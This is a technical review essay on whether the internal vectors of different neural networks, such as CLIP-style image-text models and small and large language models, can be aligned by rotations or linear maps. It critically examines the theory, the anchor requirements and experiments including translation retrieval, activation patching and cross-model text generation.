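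In simulations with Gaussian factors, a linear readout of LeJEPA's vectors recovered more than 99.9% of the variance of up to 2,048 factors. A contrastive loss with a fixed setting recovered only 73% at that size, which Klindt and colleagues attribute to estimation problems rather than to the theory. They also tested pictures of a simulated robot arm with two joints. The joint angles linearly explained up to 95% of the variance of the encoder's vectors when drawn from a Gaussian, but never more than half when recorded while the arm pursued goals. Those recordings violated other assumptions besides the Gaussian one, so the drop isn't due to the shape of the distribution alone.

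### The argument for image-text models

CLIP and similar models do not fully satisfy either set of assumptions, but their vectors have length 1. *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning* (Gupta, Kansal and colleagues, 2026) builds on this with an argument that doesn't rely on hidden factors and starts from what the models are trained to learn.

In training, the model has to pick out a picture's true caption from N candidates. Let r(x, y) = p(x, y) / (p(x)p(y)), which is how many times more often a picture and a caption occur together than they would by chance. By Bayes' rule, the probability that candidate yⱼ is the true caption is r(x, yⱼ) divided by the sum of r(x, yₖ) over all candidates. The model estimates this probability by applying a softmax to its score,

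s(x, y) = f(x)·g(y)/τ + b.

The estimate is exact if s(x, y) equals log r(x, y) plus any term that depends only on the picture, because such a term cancels. Training also runs the task in reverse, finding the picture for a given caption, and this permits only an extra term that depends on the caption. To satisfy both, the term must be a constant C, so the best possible score is

s(x, y) = log r(x, y) + C.

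The quantity log r(x, y) is the pointwise mutual information of the picture and the caption. It depends only on the data, so two models that reach the optimum on the same data have the same scores up to a constant.

Different companies train on different datasets, which Gupta and colleagues treat as selections from one common distribution. Each selection keeps a picture x with weight u(x) and a caption y with weight v(y), independently of each other. They also assume that the average weight of a picture's possible captions is the same for every picture, and that the average weight of a caption's possible pictures is the same for every caption. Under these assumptions, selection changes the pointwise mutual information only by a constant, so models trained on different datasets still have the same optimal scores up to a constant.

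From here on they assume that the dot products themselves agree. Take as many captions as the target space has dimensions, with linearly independent target vectors, and suppose that f(x)·g(yᵢ) = f̃(x)·g̃(yᵢ) for every picture x and each of these captions. With the text vectors as the columns of G and G̃, this becomes f(x)G = f̃(x)G̃, so

f̃(x) = f(x)A, with A = GG̃⁻¹.

The image vectors are thus linearly related. Suppose the two models also give the same dot products between every caption and a set of pictures whose vectors span the source space. Then the text vectors satisfy g(y) = g̃(y)Aᵀ, and if the spaces have equal dimension, g̃(y) = g(y)(Aᵀ)⁻¹. Text therefore needs a different map from images unless A is a rotation, in which case (Aᵀ)⁻¹ = A and the same map works for both.

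Since f(x) and f(x)A both have length 1, the symmetric matrix M = AAᵀ − I satisfies f(x)Mf(x)ᵀ = 0 for every picture. Each picture gives one linear equation in the entries of M. If the pictures are varied enough that only M = 0 solves all the equations, then AAᵀ = I and A is a rotation. Gupta and colleagues state this diversity condition as the requirement that the matrices f(x)ᵀf(x) span the space of all symmetric d × d matrices.

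Checking that a linear map preserves the lengths of picture vectors proves that the map is orthogonal only if there are enough suitable pictures, at least d(d + 1)/2 in d dimensions. Pictures that merely span the space can be too few. In two dimensions, for example, the map that keeps (1, 0) in place and sends (0, 1) to (0.6, 0.8) preserves both lengths but is not orthogonal. A third picture at (0.6, 0.8) shows this, because the map sends its vector to (1.08, 0.64), which has length 1.26 instead of 1.

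### Where real models break the premises

The diversity condition requires at least d(d + 1)/2 pictures, which is 131,328 for 512 dimensions and 295,296 for 768. Gupta and colleagues fitted maps on datasets of 2,820 to 50,000 training pictures, so none of these datasets can meet the condition alone. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and it could hold over a wider range of pictures if the dot products agreed there too. But the experiments can't confirm that the lengths alone rule out a stretch, and a Procrustes fit returns a rotation whether or not the true relation is one.

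The dot products can't match the pointwise mutual information exactly either. Cosines lie between −1 and 1, and in d dimensions a table of scores for any set of pictures and captions has rank at most d + 1, while pointwise mutual information has neither limit. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real scores are a low-rank approximation, and two models may approximate the same quantity differently. Differences in the constant or the temperature matter less, because subtracting one caption's score from another's, as in the softmax proof, removes the constant, and a change of temperature only rescales the map.

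The account of data selection is also doubtful for one of the tested models, which was trained on LAION-400M. This public collection of 400 million image-text pairs leaves out pairs that CLIP scored as poor matches. Such a filter judges the picture and caption together, so separate weights u(x) and v(y) can't describe it. Even a filter on captions alone can be a problem for the account, because it can affect some pictures more than others. If a dataset keeps only English captions, for instance, a photograph of a street in Tokyo is more likely to lose its caption than one of a street in London.

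Gupta and colleagues prove that if two models' cosines approximately agree, their image vectors differ by roughly a rotation, but the bound is loose. If the cosines differ by at most ε, the image vectors are linearly related to within √d·ε/σ, where d is the dimension of the target space and σ is the smallest singular value of G̃. Making the linear map orthogonal at least triples this error bound. Since the columns of G̃ have length 1, σ is at most 1. With 512 dimensions, the final bound therefore exceeds 2, the greatest possible distance between two unit vectors, once ε is above about 0.025. The theory explains why a rotation is plausible, but experiments are needed to show how well one fits.

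### How well one rotation fits images and text

The experiments covered three pairs of models. The first pair was two CLIP models of the same design, one trained by OpenAI on its own data and the other on LAION-400M. The other two paired a larger OpenAI CLIP with SigLIP, whose loss is computed separately for each image-text pair, and with FLAVA. The five datasets were Oxford Pets (37 breeds), CIFAR-100 and Caltech-101 (about 100 classes each), STL10 (10 classes) and DTD (47 textures). The text inputs were short prompts for each class, such as "a photo of a" followed by the class name.

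*Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning* fitted the rotation on centred image vectors only. To map a text vector, it subtracted the source model's mean text vector, applied the same rotation, and added the target model's mean text vector. On Oxford Pets, the rotation raised the average cosine between a mapped image vector and its target from near zero to about 0.8–0.9. For text vectors, the paper's project page reports a rise from near zero to about 0.6–0.8. Results on the other datasets followed the same pattern.

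A map fitted on images also works on text, even though image and text vectors occupy separate regions of the sphere in these models, a separation known as the modality gap. The fit on images doesn't guarantee this, because many maps agree on the image region but differ on the text region. One would expect the transfer if the two models' image-text dot products roughly agree.

However, a cosine of 0.9 corresponds to an angle of 26° and one of 0.6 to an angle of 53°, so the mapped vectors still differ noticeably from their targets. Adding the target mean also raises the cosine on its own. Even a map that ignored its input and sent every prompt to the target's mean text vector could score well. Its average cosine with the true target vectors would equal the length of that mean vector, which is large when all the prompts are similar.

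Gupta and colleagues measured the effect of centring by also fitting a rotation to the uncentred vectors. Without centring, the cosines for both images and text were much lower, but retrieval and classification changed only modestly. If the models differed by an exact rotation, that rotation would map one model's mean to the other's, and centring would make no difference. The models therefore also differ by a shift, which need not be the same for images and text. Computing the text shift requires text vectors from both models, so only the uncentred map aligns text without them.

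Retrieval is better evidence than the cosines, because a map that sends every prompt to the same place can't identify classes. Retrieval was near chance before the rotation, but afterwards the nearest target prompt was nearly always the right one. But each search covered only 10 to 100 prompts, compared with 200,000 candidates in some of the word-vector tests. For images, any neighbour from the right class counted as correct, even if it was a different picture.

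A further theorem shows how retrieval can succeed even when the cosines are well below 1. Each prompt's vector is the sum of a part u inside the space spanned by the image vectors and a remainder w outside it. If the image-prompt dot products agree across the two models, a rotation that maps one model's image vectors exactly onto the other's also aligns the u parts, but it need not align the remainders. Let γ be the smallest margin by which a prompt's u has a larger dot product with itself than with another prompt's u, and let η be the largest absolute dot product between a mapped remainder and a target remainder. If γ > 2η, every mapped prompt has its largest dot product with its own counterpart in the target model.

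The researchers also used the mapped vectors to classify pictures, by finding the prompt with the highest cosine. They tested three combinations: mapped images with the target's own prompts, the target's own images with mapped prompts, and mapped images with mapped prompts. Accuracy remained high in all three. But when both are mapped by an uncentred rotation, the test can't show whether the rotation is right. Any rotation, even a random one, preserves the dot products between images and prompts, so the accuracy is exactly that of the source model. With centring, the added means change the scores, but the dot products between the centred images and prompts still don't depend on the rotation. The two tests that mix mapped and original vectors are more informative.

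### Why more flexible maps do worse on text

Gupta and colleagues compared the rotation with an unrestricted linear map and a small neural network, all fitted on images. The more flexible maps brought images closer to their targets. The rotation did better at classification, both when mapped prompts were used to classify the target model's images and when images and prompts were both mapped. However, a rotation has a built-in advantage in the second test. For retrieval within images or within text, no map was clearly better.

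The paper's main text reports that the rotation gave the highest text cosines on Oxford Pets, but the appendix, which covers Pets, Caltech-101 and CIFAR-100, states that the linear map and the neural network gave higher ones. Because of this conflict, the case for the rotation depends on the classification results.

The theorem suggests why a linear map fitted on images can fail on text. If images need the map A, text needs (Aᵀ)⁻¹, which reverses any stretch in A. Suppose A doubles the second coordinate. It sends an image vector (1, 1) to (1, 2), so a text vector (1, 1) should go to (1, 0.5) to keep their dot product at 2. Applying A to the text as well gives (1, 2) and a dot product of 5. A stretch that corrects a real difference between the models' image vectors therefore makes the text worse. A rotation doesn't stretch anything, so the same map works for both images and text.

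Noise may add to the problem, because least squares shrinks directions in which the image vectors have little shared signal, and those directions may distinguish one caption from another. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the best map for text alone is a rotation. A linear map fitted on text might do better on text, but each modality would then need its own map.

### Fewer classes, other datasets and other models

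On Oxford Pets, accuracy levelled off once the fit included pictures from 10 to 15 of the 37 breeds, or roughly 800 to 1,200 pictures, even for breeds left out of the fit. The main text shows this for mapped images with mapped prompts, where a poor rotation lowers accuracy only slightly. The appendix reports the same trend for text cosines and for tests that mix mapped and original vectors, which makes the finding more convincing.

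A rotation fitted on Oxford Pets also worked on Caltech-101, and vice versa. Gupta and colleagues kept the rotation but refitted the shift by recomputing both models' image and text means on the new dataset. Other studies have tested more directly how far such maps hold beyond the anchors used to fit them.

Fitting the rotation on text and applying it to images worked less well. Classification improved substantially, but image retrieval and image cosines were lower than with a rotation fitted on images. One simple explanation is that the text provides too few anchors. Oxford Pets has one prompt for each of its 37 breeds, and after centring these span at most 36 of the 512 or 768 dimensions, which leaves the rotation undetermined in the rest.

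Transfer was stronger between two OpenAI CLIP models that probably shared their training data and differed only in architecture. This fits the theory, in which models with the same data have the same optimal scores. A rotation from a 512-dimensional CLIP space into a 768-dimensional one also kept classification accuracy high, even though its outputs lie in only part of the larger space.

Rotating from model A to B and then from B to C did almost as well as a rotation fitted directly from A to C. Rotating from A to B and back nearly restored the original accuracy, but this test is weak because, when both rotations are fitted on the same pairs, the best rotation from B to A is the inverse of the best one from A to B. The researchers fitted the two on different random samples, but each sample held 95% of the training pairs, so at least 90% of the pairs were in both.

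Gupta and colleagues note that they mainly tested broad classes, and that they did not establish gains for fine-grained retrieval or train decoders to check whether finer details can still be recovered after the rotation. The face tests, however, required telling individuals apart, and on the largest sample a linear map from CLIP to ALIGN did slightly better than the rotation.

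## Does a rotation also carry hidden states between language models?

A rotation between small language models trained on different languages finds the translation of a sentence more often than an affine map does. It can also carry some factual information into the other model's predictions. It is still unknown whether a rotation can carry hidden states between larger models, because the main test of text generation used only affine maps.

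Language models are a harder case than image-text models such as CLIP. A language model produces a hidden state for every token (a word or a piece of a word) at every layer, rather than one vector per input. Its training also doesn't give hidden states a fixed length, and the argument for a rotation between image-text models depended on the vectors having one.

### Nine models in nine languages

Zhou and colleagues asked whether language models must train together to represent translations in similar ways. They used the Arabic, Chinese, English, French, German, Hindi, Japanese, Russian and Spanish models from Goldfish, a family of small models each trained on a single language. The nine models have the same design, with 125 million parameters, 12 layers and 768-dimensional hidden states, but each has its own vocabulary and training text. The researchers checked 5,000 lines of each training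 corpus and found that at most 0.1% of the lines in the eight non-English corpora were English, so the models had little chance to learn translations from mixed text.

To get one vector per sentence, they averaged the hidden states of its tokens and gave later tokens more weight. In these models, a token's hidden state reflects only the text up to that token, so later hidden states reflect more of the sentence.

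They first compared the models without fitting a map, using a score called centred kernel alignment (CKA). It compares the two models' tables of dot products and equals 1 only if one centred cloud is a rotated and uniformly scaled copy of the other. For one collection of translated sentences, the score at the last layer averaged 0.78, but only 0.17 after they shuffled the sentences of one language. The score tended to be lower for pairs of languages with less similar grammar (correlation −0.64 across the 36 pairs).

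They collected about 5,000 translated sentences per language pair, used 80% of them as anchors to fit the maps, and tested on the rest. The maps were a rotation, an affine map with a ridge penalty, and a neural network with one hidden layer. The table gives averages for the language models' final layer. The larger pool of candidates contains both the anchors and the test sentences.

| Map | P@1, about 1,000 candidates | P@1, about 5,000 candidates | Mean squared error |
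|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 0.0% | 2.258 |
| Rotation | 88.7% | 77.5% | 0.689 |
| Affine | 81.4% | 66.3% | 0.439 |
| Small neural network | 80.9% | 64.3% | 0.456 |

With the larger pool, the rotation had the best retrieval for all 36 language pairs, beating the affine map by an average of 11.2 points. The affine map had the lowest squared error for all 36. Least-squares shrinkage produced the same split between error and retrieval with word vectors. In word translation, reversing the regression was enough to beat the rotation, but Zhou and colleagues don't report trying this. Their result therefore shows only that the rotation beats the usual affine fit at retrieval.

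Overfitting probably explains little of the gap. There were about five anchors per dimension, so by the earlier formula an unpenalised linear fit would add error equal to about a quarter of the noise variance. The ridge penalty, which the researchers tuned on held-out data, should have reduced that error.

The affine map's lead in squared error also exaggerates how badly the rotation fits, because part of it is only a matter of size. Without a map, the squared error is ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 tr(XᵀY). If the two coordinate systems are unrelated, the trace should be close to zero, so the two clouds have a combined size of about 2.26 per coordinate, or 1.13 each on average. The rotation's error of 0.689 then implies that the singular values of XᵀY sum to about (2.26 − 0.69)/2 ≈ 0.78 in the same units. Adding the best overall scale to the rotation would lower its error to roughly

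1.13 − 0.78²/1.13 ≈ 0.58.

This would close about two fifths of the gap to the affine map without changing any angle, so retrieval would stay the same. Part of the remaining gap may arise because the affine map includes a shift, while Zhou and colleagues' formula for the rotation has no centring step.

The rotation worked best in the middle of the network. With the larger pool, P@1 from English peaked at layer 8 for French (98.1%), Chinese (97.7%) and Arabic (92.2%), and at layer 6 for Russian (98.7%).

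The shared design of the Goldfish models may have contributed to this. Zhou and colleagues also compared the English and Chinese Goldfish models with Pythia-160M and Zh-Pythia-160M, which have the same width and depth but come from other developers. CKA was high at the first and last layers and dipped in the middle, so models with different training recipes seem to differ most in the layers where the rotation between Goldfish models did best. They did not fit a rotation to these pairs or to five larger models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. For the larger models they report only CKA, which averaged 0.71 for translated sentences and 0.18 for shuffled ones.

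### What the rotation leaves unexplained

Mapped vectors can be far from their targets even when retrieval is high. For English paired with French, Russian, Chinese and Arabic at layer 8, the residual after rotation had a norm 0.79 to 0.93 times that of the target vectors, so the squared error was 62% to 86% of the targets' total squared norm. If the source and target clouds are equally large, the average cosine between a mapped vector and its partner is about 0.57 to 0.69, or an angle of 46° to 55°. Retrieval still succeeds because the other sentences are even farther away.

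Zhou and colleagues compared the effective ranks of the target and the residual to find out whether a more flexible map could have removed the residual. If the residual were concentrated in a few directions, a small correction to the rotation would be enough.

| English paired with | Effective rank, target | Effective rank, residual | Directions holding half the residual | Share of residual outside the target's top 10 directions | Outside its top 50 |
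|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 67 | 246 | 90 | 93% | 73% |
| Russian | 45 | 202 | 74 | 93% | 73% |
| Chinese | 43 | 180 | 69 | 91% | 69% |
| Arabic | 53 | 147 | 71 | 88% | 68% |

The residual occupies three to five times as many directions as the target, so a small correction would not remove most of it. Zhou and colleagues also conclude that the error lies mainly in directions the target hardly uses, and that this is why neither the affine map nor the neural network improved retrieval.

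The last two columns are weaker evidence for this than they look. If the residual were spread evenly over all 768 dimensions, about 93% of it would lie outside any 50 of them, and about 99% outside any 10. The measured shares are lower, so the residual is somewhat concentrated in the target's main directions. The target's variance is much more concentrated there, so the error is probably still smaller in proportion to the signal in those directions. But it takes 160 to 200 directions to account for 90% of the target's variance, so directions beyond the top 50 also hold some of it.

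The spread of the residual also doesn't explain why the affine map failed to improve retrieval. At the final layer, the affine map removed more than a third of the rotation's squared error, so a linear map could fit part of the residual. The residual would also spread across many directions if each model added its own unpredictable variation to a shared signal, and no map, however flexible, could remove that variation.

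A direction with little variance can still matter to the decoder. In the face tests, much of what distinguished one person from another in SAM's vectors seemed to lie in such directions. Determining whether the error is harmless therefore requires testing it on the decoder.

### Moving a fact into another model

Activation patching tests what a hidden state does. Researchers run a model on one prompt and save a hidden state, then run a model on a second prompt and overwrite one of its hidden states with the saved one. If the output changes to reflect the first prompt, the saved state contained information that the second run could use.

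Zhou and colleagues patched hidden states from the English model into models of five other languages, using 30 countries and their capitals. Suppose the English model reads "The capital of France is" and the German model reads the German for "The capital of Japan is". The researchers rotate the English model's state at the last token of "France", replace the German model's state at "Japan" with it, and check whether the German model gives a higher probability to "Paris". Pairing each country with every other gives 30 × 29 = 870 cases per language.

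They overwrite the state at every layer from a starting layer up to the twelfth, using a separate rotation for each layer. In a preliminary test within one model, patching only the last token of the prompt at a single layer had hardly any effect. Patching the country name works better because the transformer's attention mechanism can pass the new information to later tokens.

The maps were the ones already fitted for sentence matching, without any refitting. They had been fitted on weighted averages over whole sentences, and now had to carry the state of a single token, so this was a demanding test. The researchers compared four sources for the patched state:

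- The target model's own hidden state for the other country shows the best result one could expect from a cross-language map.
- The rotated English state tests the map.
- The same English state without a rotation tests whether the map is needed.
- A random vector with the same mean and covariance as the English model's states tests whether any disturbance would do.

A case counts as a success if the probability of the new capital rises. The target models' own states succeeded in 76% to 98% of cases, depending on the language, and the rotated English states in 66% to 85%. Random vectors succeeded about half the time, as expected by chance, and unrotated English states clearly less than half the time. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the unrotated states carry a consistent signal which the target model reads in the wrong coordinates.

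The score doesn't require the model's prediction to flip, although the researchers describe the result that way. A rise in the new capital's probability from one in a million to two in a million counts as a success, and if the capital's name has several tokens, only the first is scored. The score therefore shows which way the patch pushes the prediction, but not whether the model would then write the new capital.

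A more serious gap is that the controls don't include a third country. Overwriting the state at "Japan" also removes information about Japan, which could make "Tokyo" less likely and every other capital more likely, whichever country replaces it. The random vectors can't rule this out, because they don't resemble any country and the researchers didn't rotate them. A control using a rotated state for Brazil, for example, would show how much of the rise in the probability of "Paris" was specific to France.

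The choice of starting layer also inflates the headline figures. For each target language, the researchers picked the layer between 1 and 8 at which the rotation stood out most from the controls. When they fixed the start at layer 2, the success rate from English to German fell from 85% to 79.7%, still far above chance. They used this fixed start to test six more kinds of fact between the same two models.

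| Fact | Cases | German model's own state | Rotated English state | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country → capital | 870 | 97.6% | 79.7% | 48.5% |
| City → country | 870 | 96.2% | 74.7% | 43.3% |
| Country → continent | 398 | 87.9% | 53.3% | 5.3% |
| Landmark → city | 450 | 76.7% | 60.7% | 38.9% |
| Work → author | 132 | 54.5% | 47.0% | 17.4% |
| Work → composer | 56 | 75.0% | 78.6% | 64.3% |
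| Invention → inventor | 56 | 55.4% | 69.6% | 39.3% |

The rotation beats the random vectors on every kind of fact, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap only for composers. These intervals are probably too narrow, because they treat the cases as independent even though the 870 pairs of capitals all reuse the same 30 countries. Random vectors don't always score near 50%. For continents they succeed in only 5.3% of cases, so a score of 53.3% there is a large improvement.

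### Why the affine map dropped out

Zhou and colleagues also patched with the affine map but left it out of their main results because, they say, it made the patched vectors too large. This raised the probabilities of both capitals, and often raised the original capital's more. They therefore used a stricter measure, which requires the new capital to gain more than the original one, and the affine map's average on it was negative. But they don't report the rotation's score on this measure or the affine map's success rate on the usual one, so the size of the rotation's advantage is unknown.

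The ridge-penalised map probably enlarges vectors because it was fitted on whole sentences and then applied to single tokens. On its own anchors, such a map tends to shrink them. Averaging over a sentence smooths out much of the variation between words, so the sentence vectors may hardly vary in directions where single tokens vary a lot. A linear map can multiply such a direction by a large number while adding little error on the anchors, which makes a token's hidden state far too long, but a rotation can't. Rinaldi and colleagues choose orthogonal maps between models of different widths for a similar reason, to prevent arbitrary rescaling of poorly conditioned directions, which the data barely determine.

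If length were the whole problem, the obvious fix would be to rescale each mapped vector to the usual length of hidden states at that layer. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) uses a similar correction when transferring emotion vectors with Procrustes maps between models that read both images and text. A map between models of different widths may not preserve a vector's length, so the paper rescales each transferred vector before using it to steer the receiving model. An affine map with rescaled outputs would have been a fairer comparison for the rotation, which needs no rescaling if both models' hidden states are about equally long.

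The correction might not have helped. Many transformers rescale every hidden state to a standard size before computing attention. If the Goldfish models do this too, multiplying a patched state by any positive number would make almost no difference in this experiment, because the researchers overwrite the same position at each later layer. The affine map's failure would then have to come from the direction of its output.

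Zhou and colleagues describe the effect as a uniform shift that doesn't depend on the new country, which suggests that the mapped vectors for different countries had too much in common. Correcting their lengths would not remove that common part. A more informative test would use the stricter measure to compare the rotation with an affine map fitted on the hidden states of single words, with lengths corrected.

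### Generating text through another model's output layer

Generating text with larger models is a harder test, because the map must work at every step and each error becomes part of the next step's input. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Secure Linear Alignment of Large Language Models*, tested this on 34 pairs of models with 270 million to 32 billion parameters. They mainly wanted to let a client use another company's classifier without revealing the client's data. Linear maps suit this purpose because applying them to encrypted numbers takes little computation.

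They fitted an affine map, with a very small ridge penalty, between the final hidden states of two models on 4,000 training examples. Because the models may split text into tokens differently, they paired each source token with the first target token that ends at the same character or later. To generate text, the source model processes the prompt, the map converts its last hidden state, and the target model's frozen output layer chooses the next token. That token goes back into the source model, and the process repeats.

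Here the decoder is just the output layer, a single matrix that scores every token in the vocabulary. The map therefore only has to get the scores of the likely next tokens in the right order.

Two language models rated the answers to 100 everyday instructions on a scale from 1 to 10. These are some of the pairs.

| Source → target | Tokens that match | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B → Llama-3-8B | 92.5% | 4.47 |
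| Llama-3-8B → Qwen2.5-7B | 92.5% | 3.90 |
| Mistral-Nemo → Qwen2.5-14B | 67.2% | 4.13 |
| Qwen2.5-14B → Mistral-Nemo | 67.2% | 1.86 |
| Qwen3-4B → Gemma-3-27B | 22.7% | 1.31 |
| Llama-3.2-1B → Llama-3-8B | 100% | 1.83 |

The best pairs scored between 3.9 and 4.7, while large single models scored 6.5 to 7.1. Human raters gave the better pairs 3.0 out of 5 and large single models 4.5. The text from good pairs was mostly fluent but sometimes repeated itself. For example, an answer about dogs' sense of smell, which Llama-3-8B produced through Qwen2.5-14B's output layer, ended by repeating "highly specialized" over and over.

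Among 23 pairs of larger models, the rating correlated at 0.90 with the share of tokens that match when both models split the same text. The final hidden state is mainly a prediction of the next token, so a map has little to align if the two models split the text differently and therefore predict different tokens. But matching tokens are not enough. Mapping between Mistral-Nemo and Qwen2.5-14B works well in one direction and badly in the other, although the share of matching tokens is the same. Mapping between Llama-3.2-1B and a larger model of the same family fails even though their tokens match completely. Gorbett and Jana attribute failures like this to the limited capacity of small source models.

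In a test with 100 multiple-choice questions, accuracy after the transfer depended heavily on which model supplied the hidden states. Qwen2.5-7B alone answered 70% correctly and Llama-3-8B alone 58%. Qwen's hidden states scored 68% when passed through Llama's output layer, better than Llama itself, while Llama's scored 48% through Qwen's. The map only had to preserve the choice among four letters, much less information than free text requires.

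The same kind of map also let classifiers trained on one text-embedding model's vectors use another model's vectors. In 12 tests with sentiment, question and news-topic data, this switch lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 5.8 points. The loss was larger on a task that requires deciding whether one sentence follows from another, where mapping Qwen's vectors to a classifier built for a Mistral model lowered accuracy from 87.9% to 78.5%.

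These results fit the theorem on softmax models, which predicts a linear map but not necessarily a rotation. Gorbett and Jana didn't test an orthogonal map, so their experiments can't show how much quality a rotation would preserve. In *StateBridge*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that replacing Procrustes with ridge regression cut average accuracy from 82.4% to 74.9%, but their sender and receiver were copies of the same model.

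### Rotations and linear maps across sixteen models

In *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, Wu and Khosla (2026) compared Procrustes rotations with unrestricted linear maps more broadly, using English sentences and 16 models, from BERT and GPT-2 to Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. For each sentence, they averaged the hidden states of the next-to-last layer. They then fitted both kinds of map to these averages and scored each by the correlation between mapped and true vectors.

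They wanted to know which features of a sentence the models represent in the same way. They fitted each map on ordinary sentences and kept it fixed, then fed one model an altered sentence and checked how well its mapped vector still matched the other model's vector for the original. For example, they swapped "The president advised the doctor" for "The doctor advised the president", or "Nobody is riding the bicycle on one wheel" for "A person is riding the bicycle on one wheel".

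Changing a negation lowered the match sharply, but swapping who did what to whom or reversing the order of two sentences hardly lowered it. Rotations and linear maps ranked these changes in the same order. So a rotation can match two models' vectors well even when the sentences have different meanings, if they use nearly the same words. The match doesn't depend only on the words, though, because in other tests shuffling the words of a sentence lowered it more than paraphrasing did, for both kinds of map.

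The agreement suggests that the rotation captures the same shared features as the linear map. It doesn't show that the two fit equally well, because one map can score higher in every condition even if both rank the conditions identically. Wu and Khosla discuss the order of the scores but not the gap between the maps, so their study doesn't measure how much the rotation constraint worsens the fit. Correlation scores also miss some of the difference between the maps because they ignore overall scale.

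Another of their tests shows a limit on how well any rotation could fit. They ranked the distances between all pairs of sentences in each model and compared the rankings across models. If the vectors differed only by a rotation, the rankings would be almost identical. For 10,000 sentences from the web, the rank correlation averaged about 0.53 for all pairs of sentences, but only about 0.10 for pairs made of a sentence and its nearest 0.5%. The rankings match much better on which topics are far apart than on the order of similar sentences.

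Some of this drop would occur even if the models differed equally at every scale, because the distances within a small neighbourhood are so similar that small discrepancies can change their order. The finding is also compatible with the high retrieval scores between the Goldfish models, which depend only on whether the correct translation is the nearest neighbour.

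## How many anchors are needed, and does the map hold beyond them?

Anchors determine a rotation only along the directions in which they vary. A unique best rotation in d dimensions requires at least d + 1 anchors, because centring removes one direction. But having enough anchors doesn't guarantee that the map works on new inputs. Maps fitted between language models on thousands of ordinary questions still failed on some kinds of text until researchers added similar examples to the anchors.

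### What too few anchors leave open

Suppose that XᵀY has only r non-zero singular values, with r smaller than d. With n centred anchors, r is at most n − 1. Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Fact-Checking*, describe all the best rotations in this case. Let U₁ and V₁ contain the singular vectors that belong to the non-zero singular values, and U₀ and V₀ the remaining d − r. Then

Q = U₁V₁ᵀ + U₀WV₀ᵀ

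has the same, smallest possible error on the anchors for every orthogonal matrix W of size d − r. The anchors determine the first term but leave W completely free. With 750 anchors in 4,096 dimensions, W has about 5.6 million free parameters, two thirds of all those in the rotation.

Three dimensions are enough to show the effect. Suppose the true relation is a quarter turn about the third axis, which sends (a, b, c) to (−b, a, c). The anchors are (1, 0, 0), (−1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 0), which all lie in the plane of the first two axes. Two orthogonal maps fit them perfectly, the true quarter turn and the same turn combined with a flip of the third axis.

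| New input | True target | One best rotation | The other best rotation | Least-squares map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0) | (0, 4, 0) | (0, 4, 0) | (0, 4, 0) | (0, 4, 0) |
| (4, 0, 3) | (0, 4, 3) | (0, 4, 3) | (0, 4, −3) | (0, 4, 0) |
| (0, 0, 3) | (0, 0, 3) | (0, 0, 3) | (0, 0, −3) | (0, 0, 0) |

All the maps agree inside the plane spanned by the anchors. Outside it, an orthogonal map preserves the length of the third coordinate, but the anchors don't determine its sign. The least-squares map given by the pseudoinverse sets that coordinate to zero. Ridge regression also sends anything perpendicular to the anchors to zero, whatever its penalty. For the input (4, 0, 3), the squared error is 9 with least squares and either 0 or 36 with an orthogonal map, which averages 18 if both signs are equally likely.

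When the anchors leave many directions undetermined, a randomly chosen direction is usually almost perpendicular to the correct one. If the part of a vector outside the anchors' span has length ℓ in both models, it adds about 2ℓ² to the rotation's squared error but only ℓ² to the least-squares map's.

Rotations have nevertheless often done better than least squares with few anchors. They don't magnify noise inside the anchors' span, where most of a typical vector may lie. Ahmad and colleagues measured this share for rotations between languages within a single model, where the same algebra applies. They fitted the rotations on 750 factual claims, using hidden states with at least 3,072 dimensions. In the two models they checked, on average at least 98.3% of the squared length of new claims' hidden states lay inside the span. Their score was the probability that the model ranks a random true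 claim above a random false one, and choosing a different W changed it by less than 0.001.

On that measure, the rotation raised the average for eight models from 0.820 to 0.853, whereas a ridge map lowered it to 0.786. The share of each vector outside the span is too small to explain the ridge map's failure, so Ahmad and colleagues also point to the way the map rescales directions inside the span.

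These claims were unusually uniform. Almost three quarters followed one of three templates (twin cities, shared borders and official languages), so the new claims closely resembled the anchors. If the inputs were more varied, 750 anchors would probably cover less of their range. Maiorca and colleagues used about one anchor per dimension in the stitching tests described earlier. The rotations between CLIP models stopped improving at roughly 800 to 1,200 pictures.

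### Maps between language models outside their domain

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of how far such maps extend, in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*. They mapped between all 110 ordered pairs of 11 language models, which came from five families and had 1 to 72 billion parameters. They fitted ridge maps and a non-linear map but no rotation, so their results apply to rotations only by analogy.

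The prompts came from nine domains, including school arithmetic, law, programming and questions in Spanish. For each prompt, the researchers took the hidden state of the last token and scaled it to length 1. They scored the maps by R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the squared error to the variance of the target vectors. A perfect map scores 1, and predicting the mean target vector every time would score 0. The table gives average scores on new prompts for layers halfway through the models.

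| Anchors for the ridge map | Tested on | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 600 prompts from one domain | The same domain | 0.48 |
| 600 prompts from one domain | The other eight domains | −1.94 |
| 600 prompts spread over all nine domains | All nine domains | 0.27 |
| 5,400 prompts, 600 from each domain | All nine domains | 0.47 |
| Prompts from eight domains | The ninth domain | −0.62 |

A single map can therefore align all nine domains almost as well as nine specialised maps if it is fitted to enough anchors from each domain. A map fitted to anchors from only eight of the domains does not align the ninth as well.

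The negative scores may overstate how badly the map fails, because R² compares the error with the variance around the new domain's own mean. If a map fitted on law questions sent every arithmetic question to the average law vector, its R² would be minus the squared distance between the two domains' averages, divided by the variance of the arithmetic vectors. A score of −1.94 could therefore come mostly from putting the whole domain in the wrong place. Recomputing each model's mean on the new domain would correct that part of the error. Gupta and colleagues did this when they reused a rotation between CLIP models on another set of pictures, which may be one reason it carried over so well.

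A rotation could do even worse than a ridge map on this measure. If the difference between two domains lies outside the anchors' span, the ridge map drops it, but the rotation keeps it and maps it to an arbitrary direction.

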